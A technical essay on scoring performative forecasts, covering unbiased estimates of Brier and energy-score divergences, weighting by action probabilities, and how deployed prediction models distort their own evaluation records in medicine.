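A single outcome is not enough to estimate the divergence $(p-f)^2$, which is quadratic in $p$. A payment based on one outcome has one value after a success and another after a failure, so its average is linear in $p$.

Two cases are enough. Suppose the principal takes the same action twice after the same forecast and observes $y_1$ and $y_2$. If the two outcomes are independent, the average product of the forecast errors is

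$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y_1-f)(y_2-f)\bigr]\;=\;(p-f)(p-f)\;=\;(p-f)^2.$$

Squaring one error instead gives the ordinary Brier loss, which averages $(p-f)^2+p(1-p)$. The entropy term, $p(1-p)$, appears because squaring the error multiplies the outcome's randomness by itself. Multiplying errors from different cases avoids this.

With more cases, the procedure is as follows:

1. The forecaster reports a conditional forecast, and the principal keeps it unchanged for $n$ cases.
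2. In each case, the principal applies the decision rule and records the action and the outcome.
3. The principal groups the cases by action.
4. Within each group, the principal averages the product of the errors over all pairs of different cases.
5. The principal averages the groups, giving each a weight equal to its share of the cases, and charges the forecaster the result.

The principal does not need to know the action probabilities, because actions with a higher probability make up a larger share of the cases.

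Boeken and colleagues write step 4 in another form. Let $n_a$ be the number of cases with action $a$, and $\hat p_a$ the observed frequency of success among them. The products over all pairs, including each case paired with itself, add up to $n_a^2(\hat p_a-f_a)^2$. The cases paired with themselves account for $n_a(\hat p_a-f_a)^2+n_a\hat p_a(1-\hat p_a)$ of this. Subtracting, and dividing by the number of remaining pairs, gives

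$$\frac{1}{n_a(n_a-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}(y_i-f_a)(y_j-f_a)\;=\;(\hat p_a-f_a)^2-\frac{\hat p_a(1-\hat p_a)}{n_a-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the estimator for one group. Its first term, the squared gap between forecast and frequency, is too large on average by $p_a(1-p_a)/n_a$, because the frequency varies by chance around the true probability. The second term has this same average, so subtracting it removes the bias.

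Any unbiased estimate of the divergence makes honesty optimal for a forecaster who cares only about the average payment, because such a forecaster then minimizes the divergence itself. This holds for any number of cases and any variance of the estimate, though both matter to a risk-averse forecaster and to a principal who wants to learn who forecasts well.

Leaving out the correction would bring back the incentive to steer, because the expected loss would still include the entropy divided by the number of cases, $n$. Under the higher-forecast rule, all cases have the same action, so the average loss is $0.25/n$ for an honest report and $0.1875/n$ for the report of 0.2 and 0.25. The dishonest report has the lower loss for every $n$, though its advantage shrinks as $n$ grows. Under the threshold rule without the coin, reporting 0.4 for both actions has a lower average loss than honesty with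 two cases (0.116 against 0.125) but not with three.

The cases also have to be independent. If a common cause influences both outcomes, their covariance is added to the expected product, and the forecaster gains by steering toward actions with a low covariance. In the extreme case where one storm decides every outcome, the product is the ordinary Brier loss. A forecaster who is unsure of the true probability that all the cases share will also see their outcomes as correlated, which adds a covariance to the product the forecaster expects.

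### Why the estimate can be negative

Suppose the forecaster reports 0.7 for action 0 and 0.4 for action 1. Over ten cases, the principal takes action 0 six times, with three successes, and action 1 four times, with one success.

| Action | Forecast | Frequency | Squared gap | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 3/6 | 0.04 | 0.25/5 = 0.05 | −0.01 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1/4 | 0.0225 | 0.1875/3 = 0.0625 | −0.04 |

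The estimated divergence is 0.6 × (−0.01) + 0.4 × (−0.04) = −0.022, although the divergence itself cannot be negative.

Some negative estimates are unavoidable. If the forecast is correct, the estimate has to average zero, so negative values have to offset any positive ones. An estimate that was never negative would have to be zero for every possible set of outcomes, so it could not detect wrong forecasts.

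In this sample the frequencies happen to equal the true probabilities of the running example, so the uncorrected squared gaps are exactly right and average 0.033, but the principal cannot know this. Chance inflates the gap in most samples, and the correction subtracts the average inflation from every sample, including the few that have none. With only ten cases, the correction is larger than the divergence.

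A principal might be tempted to replace negative estimates with zero, which looks harmless and is not. With two cases of the same action, the forecaster would pay $(1-f)^2$ after two successes, $f^2$ after two failures and nothing after one of each. The expected charge is

$$p^2(1-f)^2+(1-p)^2f^2,$$

which is lowest at $f=p^2/\bigl(p^2+(1-p)^2\bigr)$. For action 1, with a true probability of 0.25, the best report would be 0.1. Steering would pay again too, because an honest forecaster would pay 0.125 on average under action 0 and 0.070 under action 1. The principal therefore has to credit the forecaster when the estimate is negative. A fixed fee of 1 per sample, minus the estimate, keeps the payment from falling below zero without affecting the incentives.

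### Actions that occur only once

A group with a single case contains no pairs, so it gives no estimate. Boeken and colleagues require at least two cases for every action, and state their result for sample sizes at which the estimate is well defined. But if the principal draws actions at random, no fixed sample size guarantees two cases for every action. With ten cases and a one-in-six chance of action 1, about a third of samples contain exactly one case of action 1.

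The simplest solution is to drop such groups. An action's squared error then counts, on average, with the weight

$$\pi(a)\,\bigl[\,1-(1-\pi(a))^{n-1}\,\bigr]$$

instead of $\pi(a)$. The bracket is the chance that a given case with action $a$ has at least one partner among the other cases. With ten cases, the weight of an action with probability 1/6 falls from 0.167 to 0.134. An action with probability 0.01 keeps only about a twelfth of its weight.

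The result is no longer an unbiased estimate of the performative divergence, but honesty remains optimal. The expected penalty is still a sum of squared errors, each multiplied by a positive number, and it is zero only if every forecast with a chance of being tested is right. These multipliers may depend on the report, so the principal can weight the groups by any positive numbers computed from the forecast and the actions taken, as long as they don't depend on the outcomes. This is an advantage over weighted scores, where capping the weights let the forecaster gain by misreporting.

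Charging the ordinary Brier loss for the unpaired cases would be a mistake because it would put their entropy back into the payment. A principal who is able to take each drawn action in two consecutive cases can avoid unpaired cases. The product of the two errors, averaged over the pairs, is then an exactly unbiased estimate of the performative divergence.

### Outcomes on a continuous scale

Many forecasts concern quantities, such as a temperature or a delivery time. For these, Boeken and colleagues use the *energy score*. Written as a loss, it is

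$$\mathbb{E}|Y-y|\;-\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|,$$

where $y$ is the outcome and $Y$ and $Y'$ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution. The loss is the average distance between forecast and outcome, less an allowance for the forecast's own spread. For an event coded as 0 or 1, it equals the Brier loss.

Its divergence consists of distances between pairs, so pairs of cases are again enough. Boeken and colleagues estimate it for each action by

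$$\frac{1}{n_a}\sum_i \mathbb{E}|Y-y_i|\;-\;\frac{1}{2n_a(n_a-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}|y_i-y_j|\;-\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|.$$

The first term measures the average distance between an outcome and a draw from the forecast. The other two subtract half the average distance between two outcomes and half the average distance between two draws from the forecast. If the outcomes and the forecast have the same distribution, all three average distances are equal, so the estimate averages zero.

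Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to a delivery by one route taking 10 or 20 days. Three deliveries take 12, 14 and 16 days. Each time is on average 5 days from the two forecast values, so the first term is 5. The three times differ from one another by 2, 2 and 4 days, and half the average difference is 1.33. Two draws from the forecast differ by 5 days on average, and half of that is 2.5. The estimate is 5 − 1.33 − 2.5 = 1.17 days, which reflects the clustering of deliveries in the middle, where the forecast put no probability.

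For outcomes with several dimensions, the principal replaces the absolute differences with Euclidean distances, which gives the energy score. This score is strictly proper for distributions with a finite average distance from the origin. If the forecast is a simulation with no convenient formula, the principal can replace the expectations with independent simulated draws, and the estimate remains unbiased.

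### Which scoring rules allow it

The Brier and energy scores work because their divergences involve the outcome probabilities only up to the second power. The logarithmic score is the other standard rule, but no fixed number of cases can give an unbiased estimate of its divergence.

Suppose a yes-or-no event has probability $p$ under one action, and we observe $n$ cases. A particular sequence with $k$ successes has probability $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. The average of any estimate is the sum of its values over all sequences, each weighted by the sequence's probability, so it is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $n$. A quantity that is not a polynomial in $p$ therefore has no unbiased estimate. This rules out the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the logarithmic score, which contains $p\ln p$.

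In the other direction, every polynomial of degree up to $n$ has an unbiased estimate, because the product of $m$ different outcomes averages $p^m$. A rule's divergence is a polynomial in $p$ exactly when its entropy is. With only two cases per action, this leaves the Brier score and rescaled versions of it. With three, the principal could choose a rule whose entropy is $-p^3$. Its divergence is

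$$p^3-3f^2p+2f^3\;=\;(p-f)^2\,(p+2f),$$

and replacing $p^3$ with $y_1y_2y_3$ and $p$ with the observed frequency gives the estimate. This rule punishes an error of 0.1 more heavily for likely events than for unlikely ones, which a principal may want if false confidence about success is the costlier mistake.

A principal who prefers the logarithmic score can use a rule that approximates it. The entropy computed from the frequencies in $n$ cases is on average lower than the true entropy. For a fair coin and ten cases, it averages 0.640 instead of 0.693. But this average is a strictly concave polynomial in $p$, so it is the entropy of another strictly proper rule. The principal can announce that rule and charge the forecaster an unbiased estimate of its divergence. With two cases, the rule is again the Brier score, multiplied by a constant, and it approaches the logarithmic score as the number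 of cases grows.

The restriction applies only when the principal fixes the number of cases in advance. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2020) studies how to estimate $\ln p$ from a series of hits and misses. With a fixed number of draws, the logarithm of the observed frequency is unusable because there is always some chance of no hits, which would make the estimate minus infinity. Adding one to both the hits and the draws keeps the estimate finite, but any formula based on a fixed number of draws is biased.

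In inverse binomial sampling, one keeps drawing until the first hit. If it comes on draw $K$, the estimate of $\ln p$ is

$$-\Bigl(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1{K-1}\Bigr),$$

or zero if $K=1$. The term $1/k$ appears only if the first $k$ draws all miss, which has probability $(1-p)^k$. The sum in brackets therefore averages $\sum_k (1-p)^k/k$, which is the power series of $-\ln p$.

This gives an unbiased estimate for the logarithmic score. The principal takes an action, observes the outcome, and repeats the action until that outcome recurs, on repetition $K$. The charge is the ordinary logarithmic loss for the original outcome minus $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{K-1}$, which estimates the entropy. For example, if the forecast probability of success is 0.25, the original case succeeds, and the repetitions are two failures and then a success, then $K=3$. The loss is $-\ln 0.25\approx 1.386$,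 the entropy estimate is $1+\frac12=1.5$, and the charge is −0.114.

The average number of repetitions equals the number of possible outcomes. An outcome with probability $p$ takes $1/p$ repetitions on average to recur, but it is the original outcome only with probability $p$, so it adds one repetition to the average. For a yes-or-no event that can go either way, the average is two, however rare the event. But a rare original outcome takes many repetitions to recur. If success has a 1% chance and the original case succeeds, the principal has to repeat the action a hundred times on average, which is hard to justify for an action that usually fails.

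### The same correction in weather forecasting and calibration tests

Weather forecasters encountered this bias long before anyone applied the correction to performative forecasts. To check a record of rain forecasts, they group the days by forecast and compare each forecast with the frequency of rain on those days. The standard measure of *reliability* is the squared difference between the two, averaged over the forecast values. This is the uncorrected estimate above, with groups of equal forecasts instead of groups of equal actions.

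Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, point out that this measure is too large on average, so forecasters look worse calibrated than they are. Within a group of $n_d$ days, the excess is $p_d(1-p_d)/n_d$, where $p_d$ is the true chance of rain. Subtracting an estimate of this excess gives the same formula that Boeken and colleagues use for an action. According to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, the same error also makes the score that a forecaster could reach by recalibrating look better than it is, because the uncorrected figures understate the entropy that would remain.

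Ferro and Fricker also show that no decomposition of the Brier score is entirely unbiased, and offer one with smaller biases. The polynomial argument explains one obstacle. If $\pi$ is the unknown chance that a day falls into a group, we can estimate the probabilities of "in the group with rain" and "in the group without rain" from the data. The quantity $\pi p^2$ is the first probability squared, divided by the sum of the two, which is not a polynomial. Likewise, when the principal doesn't know the action probabilities and fixes the number of cases, no formula gives an exactly unbiased estimate of the performative divergence, so every estimator has this trouble with unpaired cases. The trouble goes away if the principal knows the action probabilities and can correct for them, or takes each action twice.

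The corrected estimates have higher variance, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) discusses. For a correct forecast of 0.5, the correction multiplies the standard deviation by $n/(n-1)$, which doubles it with two cases and raises it by 11% with ten.

In machine learning, the *calibration error* of a model measures how far its stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies. Its square is the Brier divergence with cases grouped by forecast. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) take a debiased estimator from the meteorological literature and prove that, for a model that can output $B$ different probabilities, the number of samples it needs grows with $\sqrt B$, instead of $B$ as for the usual estimator. The usual estimator errs upward in every group, so its errors add up, whereas the debiased estimator errs in both directions and its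 errors largely cancel. In experiments on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the debiased estimate was closer to the true calibration error.

Kumar and colleagues also warn that binning can hide calibration error, which matters for payments. Many models never output the same probability twice, so testers group similar forecasts into bins. Within a bin, forecasts that are too high cancel forecasts that are too low. For one image classifier, the estimated calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as large. In a contrived example, the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49.

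When the estimate determines a payment, a forecaster can produce such cancellations on purpose. Suppose the principal pools two cases with the same action but different chances of success, 0.6 and 0.4. The expected product of the errors is $(0.6-f_1)(0.4-f_2)$, which is zero after honest reports. Reporting 0.8 and 0.2 lowers it to −0.04, so the forecaster earns more by overstating one chance and understating the other. The principal should therefore multiply the errors of two cases only if they share one forecast and the forecaster cannot tell them apart.

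Boeken and colleagues extend their theorems to forecasts that depend on features of the case, such as a patient's age and test results. The pair estimator then needs two patients with the same features and the same treatment. If the features vary continuously, there are no such pairs. Kumar and colleagues note that estimating the true frequency for each forecast is then impossible without assumptions about how smoothly that frequency varies.

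### Actions that never occur

An action with zero probability drops out of the performative divergence, so the forecaster isn't penalized for being wrong about it. Boeken and colleagues therefore claim strict properness only for the actions that can occur. For the others, an honest forecast is optimal, but so are other forecasts.

How much this matters depends on the decision rule. Under the threshold rule without the coin, a forecaster who steers the principal to action 1 has to overstate the forecast for that action, and this forecast is then tested against the outcomes. Every report with zero divergence therefore gives 0.5 for action 0 and leads the principal to take it. The forecast for action 1 can be anything that leaves this choice unchanged. The weighted score does not prevent steering under this rule.

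Under the higher-forecast rule, however, the honest report and the report of 0.2 and 0.25 both have a divergence of zero, and the latter steers the principal to action 1. The forecaster no longer gains by steering, but it loses nothing either, so even a slight private interest in action 1 would be enough to make it steer.

Full support removes the indifference because every wrong forecast then has a positive divergence. But the penalty for a wrong forecast about an action is proportional to the probability that the principal takes that action. If the principal takes action 1 in one case out of a hundred, reporting 0.4 for it when the correct forecast is 0.25 raises the divergence by only 0.000225.

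## Choosing between weights and divergence estimates

Unlike the divergence estimate, the weighted score penalizes an error equally no matter how rare the action is, but it requires the principal to know the action probabilities, which the divergence estimate does not use.

| | Weighted score | Divergence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Action probabilities | The principal must know them | The principal need not know them |
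| Full support | Needed; without it, steering can pay | Needed only to penalize errors about every action |
| Cases per forecast | One is enough | At least two independent cases with the same action |
| Scoring rule | Any strictly proper rule | With a fixed number of cases, only some rules, such as the Brier and energy scores |
| Influence of the forecast that bypasses the action | Must be absent | Harmless if some forecast is right about the actions it leads to |
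| Penalty for an error about an action | Does not depend on the action's probability | Proportional to the action's probability |
| Forecaster unsure of the true probabilities | Honesty stays optimal | Steering can pay |

### When the principal does not know the action probabilities

Suppose a committee votes after reading the forecast, and nobody can say how likely each result was. If the committee decides $n$ similar cases under one forecast, the principal can replace $\pi(a\mid f)$ with the share of cases in which the committee chose action $a$. Let $n_a$ be the number of these cases and $L_i$ the ordinary loss in case $i$. The average weighted loss is then

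$$\frac1n\sum_i\frac{L_i}{n_{a_i}/n}\;=\;\sum_{a:\,n_a>0}\;\frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i:\,a_i=a}L_i .$$

The total number of cases cancels, so the principal adds up the average loss for each action that occurred. *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (Li, Munos and Szepesvári, 2014) notes the same identity for off-policy evaluation.

The average for each observed action is unbiased, but an action that never occurs adds nothing to the sum. The expected total is therefore

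$$\sum_a \mathbb{E}[L\mid a]\,\bigl[\,1-(1-\pi(a))^n\,\bigr].$$

In the running example, with the threshold rule and a coin flip in one case out of three, action 1 has a probability of 1/6 after an honest report. Ten cases miss it with probability (5/6)¹⁰, or about 0.16, so the expected loss is 0.407 instead of 0.4375. (Li and colleagues print the bias with a plus sign, but leaving out a positive loss makes the total too low.)

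The forecaster can exploit this bias by making the action with the higher loss rare, so that the sample is more likely to miss it. As when the principal divides by the sum of the weights, reporting 0.4 for both actions scores better than reporting honestly with up to four cases, and for any number of cases, some lie would score better if the thresholds were close enough to the true probabilities.

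The most the forecaster can gain by lying falls quickly, from 0.010 with ten cases to about a millionth with 60. A gain of a millionth would outweigh the penalty only for errors of about 0.001 or less. A principal who is sure that every action has a probability of at least roughly one in six can therefore ignore the bias after a few dozen cases, but one who knows nothing about the action probabilities cannot be sure that the bias is small enough to ignore.

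Estimated weights often give a more precise result than the true ones. With the true weights, part of the variance comes from samples that contain more or fewer cases of an action than expected. Estimated weights adjust to the actual split, which removes most of that variance. Li and colleagues show that the true weights can be worse by an arbitrarily large factor. In the running example with ten cases, the standard deviation of the average loss is 0.19 with the true weights and 0.17 with the estimated ones. Even with bias included, the typical error with the estimated weights is 0.18.

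Bias matters more when the principal adds up many scores. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* points out that the bias of a sum grows in proportion to the number of terms, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 honest forecasts with ten cases each, the total loss is too low by 3.0 on average, and its standard deviation is about 1.7.

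Not knowing the probabilities hurts the principal more when there are many actions. *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) compares the best estimators with and without this knowledge. In very large samples, the knowledge brings no benefit. In smaller samples, the worst-case squared error without it is larger by a factor proportional to the number of actions under evaluation, up to a logarithmic term. No other method that ignores the probabilities can have a much lower worst-case error than adding up the averages.

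Ma and colleagues also study a principal who knows only the smallest action probability. Adding up the averages is still near-optimal if that probability is large enough, but not if it is far below $(\log k)/n$, where $k$ is the number of actions. They construct a better estimator for this case. It is designed to minimize squared error and is somewhat biased as a result, so a principal could use it to study past forecasts but could not safely use it to pay for new ones.

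### Why a fixed number of cases always leaves a bias

Boeken and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate of the average weighted score would make honesty optimal even if the principal did not know the action probabilities. They leave open whether such an estimate exists, but none does when the number of cases is fixed.

Suppose the forecast for action 1 is 0.25. The expected Brier loss for the action is 0.1625 if it succeeds 20% of the time and 0.4625 if it succeeds 80% of the time. If the action is rare enough, $n$ cases will almost never include it, so the data look nearly the same under both success rates. Any estimate computed from the data then has nearly the same average under both, although the expected losses it should estimate differ by 0.3. So no estimate can be unbiased for every positive action probability.

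A principal who knows that every action has a probability of at least, say, 0.1 escapes this argument but still can't remove the bias. The average of any estimate from a fixed number of cases is, as before, a polynomial in the probabilities of the possible results. The chance of success under action 1 is a ratio, namely the probability of "action 1 and success" divided by the probability of action 1. A polynomial cannot equal this ratio over a whole range of action probabilities, so the estimate must be biased somewhere in the range. (A forecast of 0.5 is an exception, because its Brier loss is 0.25 whatever happens.)

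*Proper Losses for Discrete Generative Models* (Frongillo, Kimpara and Waggoner, 2022) uses the same fact to study how to judge a program that generates text, images or possible weather when the judge can only draw samples from it. The paper shows that if the judge uses the observed frequencies without a correction, and the target is a coin that lands heads 10% of the time, the best-scoring program produces heads less than 10% of the time, because its frequencies vary less. The program gains by being predictable, much as a forecaster under the ordinary score gains by steering toward predictable actions.

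### Waiting until every action has occurred

The principal can remove the bias by keeping the forecast in force until every action has occurred at least once, then adding up the average loss for each action. Every action is included, so the expected total equals the expected weighted loss. The principal does not need to know the action probabilities, but each must be positive, or the wait might never end.

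The stopping rule depends only on the actions, not on the outcomes. If the principal instead waited for a success under each action, the sample would contain too many successes.

With two actions, the average number of cases is $1/\pi(0)+1/\pi(1)-1$. In the running example this is 1.2 + 6 − 1 = 6.2, and an honest forecaster's total has a standard deviation of about 0.22. The average over six cases with known weights has a standard deviation of 0.25, so waiting loses no precision here. But if action 1 had a probability of 0.01, the principal would need about 100 cases on average, all under the same forecast.

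Setting a maximum number of cases also lets a little bias back in. *Sequential estimation in the group testing problem* (2016) proves a version of this for repeated yes-or-no trials. If a sampling plan has finitely many stopping points, the average of any estimate is again a polynomial. Drawing the number of cases at random beforehand would not help either, because the sample would still probably miss a rare enough action.

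If the forecaster earns a fee for each round of waiting, it has a new incentive to shorten the rounds and collect more fees. Rounds are shortest when the actions are equally likely, so the forecaster might steer toward equal probabilities. Agreeing on the number of rounds in advance prevents this.

### The published simulation

The simulation in which Boeken and colleagues compare the correct forecast of 0.5 and 0.25 with a wrong forecast of 0.7 and 0.45 also shows how the estimates behave with few cases. Action 1 has a probability of 1/6 under both forecasts. For each forecast, they simulated samples of 2 to 10, 21 and 46 cases and computed three estimates:

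- the divergence without the correction for chance variation;
- the divergence with the correction;
- the average weighted loss, with probabilities estimated from the same sample.

Of the three estimators, the second is reportedly unbiased, while the other two, the uncorrected divergence and the weighted loss with estimated probabilities, are biased in small samples and approach the true values in larger ones. The formulas imply the same. With ten cases, the uncorrected divergence averages 0.041 for the correct forecast (true value 0) and 0.081 for the wrong one (true value 0.04). The weighted loss with estimated probabilities averages 0.407 for the correct forecast (true value 0.4375) and 0.481 for the wrong one (true value 0.5175). By 46 cases, the bias in the weighted losses has practically disappeared.

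Boeken and colleagues mention both 10,000 data sets and 400 repetitions in describing the simulation, but don't explain how the two numbers are related. They also summarize the results by medians, although unbiasedness concerns the mean. For a correct forecast, the corrected divergence is below zero in about two-thirds of large samples, so its median is negative even though its mean is zero.

The corrected estimate needs at least two cases of each action, which is impossible in samples of two or three. With four cases, fewer than 12% of samples meet this condition. If an action occurs only once, the formula divides by zero, and the paper doesn't explain what the simulation did with such samples.

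The simulation's choice of forecasts would also hide some weighting mistakes. The wrong forecast is off by 0.2 for both actions, so the squared error is 0.04 for each, and any weighted average of the two is also 0.04. The simulation therefore could not reveal a method that gave the rare action too little weight.

### Which method detects a bad forecast sooner

To compare how many cases each method needs, suppose two forecasters report the same two forecasts as before, and the principal scores each forecaster on 60 separate cases. On average, 50 of each forecaster's cases have action 0 and 10 have action 1. The last column below gives the approximate chance that the correct forecast receives the lower loss, treating the errors as normally distributed.

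| Method | Gap between the average losses | Standard deviation, correct forecast | Standard deviation, wrong forecast | Chance of the right ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence estimate | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.026 | 93% |
| Weights from known probabilities | 0.08 | 0.079 | 0.058 | 79% |
| Weights from observed frequencies | 0.08 | 0.072 | 0.032 | 85% |

The gap is half as large with the divergence estimate, but the noise is so much smaller that the principal picks the better forecaster more often. For a correct forecast, the noise also shrinks faster as the number of cases grows. Going from 60 to 240 cases cuts the standard deviation of the divergence estimate to a quarter, about 0.002, but only halves the standard deviation with known weights, to 0.040.

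If the principal can score both forecasts on the same 60 cases, the divergence estimate's advantage narrows to about 94% against 90% for known weights. This helps the weighted score more because much of its noise affects both forecasts alike. The divergence estimate applies the same correction to both forecasts, so the correction cancels when they are compared, leaving only the difference between their ordinary Brier losses.

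The advantage also depends on which forecast is wrong. If the second forecaster is right about action 0 but reports 0.45 instead of 0.25 for action 1, the gap is still 0.04 for the weighted loss but only 0.0067 for the divergence estimate, because the principal takes action 1 in one case out of six. With separate cases, the chance of the right ranking is now about 68% for the divergence estimate, 66% for known weights and 71% for weights from observed frequencies. A principal who cares mainly about rarely taken actions therefore gains little from divergence estimates.

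### A forecaster who is unsure of the probabilities

The proofs of Boeken and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows the true model, which real forecasters rarely do. For an ordinary scoring rule without performativity, this uncertainty about the model does not matter, because the expected score depends only on the forecaster's overall probability of success. With divergence estimates, the expected score depends on more than that probability. Boeken and colleagues do not discuss this problem, but a small example shows how it can bring back the incentive to steer the outcome.

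Suppose the forecaster is certain that action 0 succeeds with probability 0.5. Action 1 is new, and its success probability is the same in every case, either 0.3 or 0.9. The forecaster considers the two equally likely, which averages to 0.6, so an honest forecaster reports 0.5 for action 0 and 0.6 for action 1. The principal decides one choice in three by coin flip and otherwise takes the action with the higher forecast.

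Let $p$ be the unknown chance of success and $\bar p$ the forecaster's average for it. The principal estimates the divergence from two cases with the same action, which share the same $p$. The forecaster therefore expects the product of the two errors to be

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y_1-f)(y_2-f)\bigr]\;=\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p-f)^2\bigr]\;=\;(\bar p-f)^2+\mathrm{Var}(p).$$

The last term is the forecaster's uncertainty about $p$, which no report can reduce. It is zero for action 0 and 0.3² = 0.09 for action 1. The forecaster can lower the expected charge only by making action 1 less likely.

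After an honest report, action 1 has probability 5/6, and the expected charge is 5/6 × 0.09 = 0.075. If the forecaster instead reports 0.5 for action 0 and just under 0.5 for action 1, the probability of action 1 falls to 1/6. The expected charge is then 1/6 × (0.01 + 0.09), or about 0.017.

| Forecasts for actions 0 and 1 | Chance of action 1 | Expected divergence estimate | Expected weighted loss |
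|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 (honest) | 5/6 | 0.075 | 0.490 |
| 0.5 and just under 0.5 | 1/6 | 0.017 | 0.500 |

By the forecaster's estimate, the lie lowers the principal's chance of success from 0.583 to 0.517. The ordinary Brier score would not reward this lie, because lying would raise the expected loss from 0.242 to 0.250.

Honest forecasting remains optimal with weights. The expected Brier loss for action 1 is $(\bar p-f)^2+\bar p(1-\bar p)$, which is lowest at $f=0.6$, and the weights remove any benefit from changing the action probabilities. The second term includes the forecaster's uncertainty, but the forecaster incurs that term in full whatever action the principal takes.

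The divergence estimate removes only the part of the loss that would remain for someone who knew $p$. For action 1, the honest forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.24, of which 0.15 is the average entropy and 0.09 comes from not knowing $p$. Subtracting the entropy removes the incentive to favor actions with predictable outcomes, but the forecaster still has a reason to favor actions whose $p$ it knows better. A doctor scored this way would have an incentive to understate the prospects of a promising new treatment whose success rate is still unclear.

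More cases under the same forecast don't help, because the expected charge for a given report doesn't depend on the number of cases. Making a larger share of choices at random helps very little. In this example, the forecaster gains by steering unless the principal makes more than about 97% of choices at random.

Letting the forecaster learn helps more. Suppose the principal collects two outcomes of action 1 and then asks for a new forecast. On average, the variance of the forecaster's belief about $p$ falls from 0.09 to 0.039, which reduces the gain from steering in the next round. So the problem is worst for actions with little history, which are often the ones the principal most needs to ask about. By steering away from such an action, the forecaster also delays the outcomes that would reduce its uncertainty.

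The principal could also pair cases from different questions. Suppose it asks about two new products whose chances of success are independent, and the honest forecast is 0.6 for both. The error on one multiplied by the error on the other then has an expected value of zero, with no contribution from the uncertainty about $p$. But as with any pooled cases, this works only if the forecaster cannot tell the two products apart.

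The principal can avoid the problem without knowing the action probabilities by waiting until every action has occurred. Each action then contributes its average Brier loss once, whatever its probability, so an uncertain forecaster still does best by reporting 0.5 and 0.6. As with ordinary weights, the forecast must affect outcomes only through the action, and every action must have some chance of being chosen.

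## Evaluating a deployed model from records of past decisions

Most prediction models in daily use receive no score, so they have no incentive to steer decisions. Their forecasts still influence decisions, which distorts the records that people use to check them. For example, some American school districts predict which students will graduate and give extra help to those who seem unlikely to. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) points out that the schools want this effect, but that it makes the model harder to train and evaluate. When the help works, students graduate despite a forecast that they would not, and the model looks wrong.

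The same weights can correct the evaluation if the evaluator first states which policy the forecasts assume. A forecast of who would graduate without extra help can be right even if the school then helps everyone at risk.

### How deployment changes the apparent accuracy

Two invented hospitals each have 200 patients, split into two equal groups. In the first, a model predicts heart attacks. Doctors used to treat nobody and now treat the high-risk group. In the second, a model predicts which cancer patients will survive six months. Doctors used to give everyone radiotherapy and now give it only to the group with the better forecast.

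| Model | Group | Forecast | Outcomes before deployment | Treatment after deployment | Outcomes after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | High risk | 40% | 40 of 100 | Started | 10 of 100 |
| Heart attack | Low risk | 10% | 10 of 100 | None, as before | 10 of 100 |
| Survival | Slow-growing tumor | 60% | 60 of 100 | Continued | 60 of 100 |
| Survival | Fast-growing tumor | 40% | 40 of 100 | Stopped | 20 of 100 |

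The first model prevents 30 heart attacks, but its forecast for the high-risk group is now four times too high. It also loses its *discrimination*, the ability to rank patients by risk. The usual measure is the *AUC*, the chance that a random patient with the outcome had a higher forecast than a random patient without it, with ties counting half. The model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The second model leads to 20 additional deaths within six months, yet its AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

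The Brier loss doesn't distinguish the two cases either. It falls from 0.165 to 0.135 in the first hospital and from 0.24 to 0.22 in the second, because both changes made outcomes more predictable.

The second hospital is based on an example in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023). A medical center wants to spare dying patients unnecessary radiotherapy, so it treats only those who are likely to live longest. But patients with fast-growing tumors, who are likely to die sooner, respond better to radiation, so the center withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit. Their survival, which the model had already predicted would be poor, gets worse, and the gap between them and the treated patients widens.

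Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simple setting. Patients differ in one yes-or-no feature. Before deployment, doctors treated either everyone or no one, and afterwards they treat only patients whose forecast exceeds a threshold. If the treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups of patients, the AUC cannot fall after deployment. The proof does not depend on the model's AUC before deployment, so a good result in a validation study does not rule this out.

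In this setting, someone who knows the old policy and whether the outcome is good or bad can still detect harm from the change in AUC. Suppose the outcome is bad and doctors used to treat no one. A rise in AUC then means that the newly treated high-risk patients are doing worse, and a fall means that they are doing better. If doctors used to treat everyone, treatment changed for the low-risk patients instead, and a rise in AUC means that they are doing better. For a good outcome, such as survival, both rules reverse.

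Van Amsterdam and colleagues also varied the size of the treatment effect in a numerical experiment. Some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even when the treatment helped on average. The researchers read American and European drug regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI as focused mostly on predictive performance, and monitoring that would not catch such cases.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no group's outcomes, so each group must have kept its old treatment or received a new one that made no difference. Their conclusion that such a model is useless for treatment decisions goes too far. If the second hospital had stopped treating the slow-growing tumors instead, survival would have stayed at 60% and 40% and the model would have remained perfectly calibrated, but 100 patients would have avoided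 the side effects.

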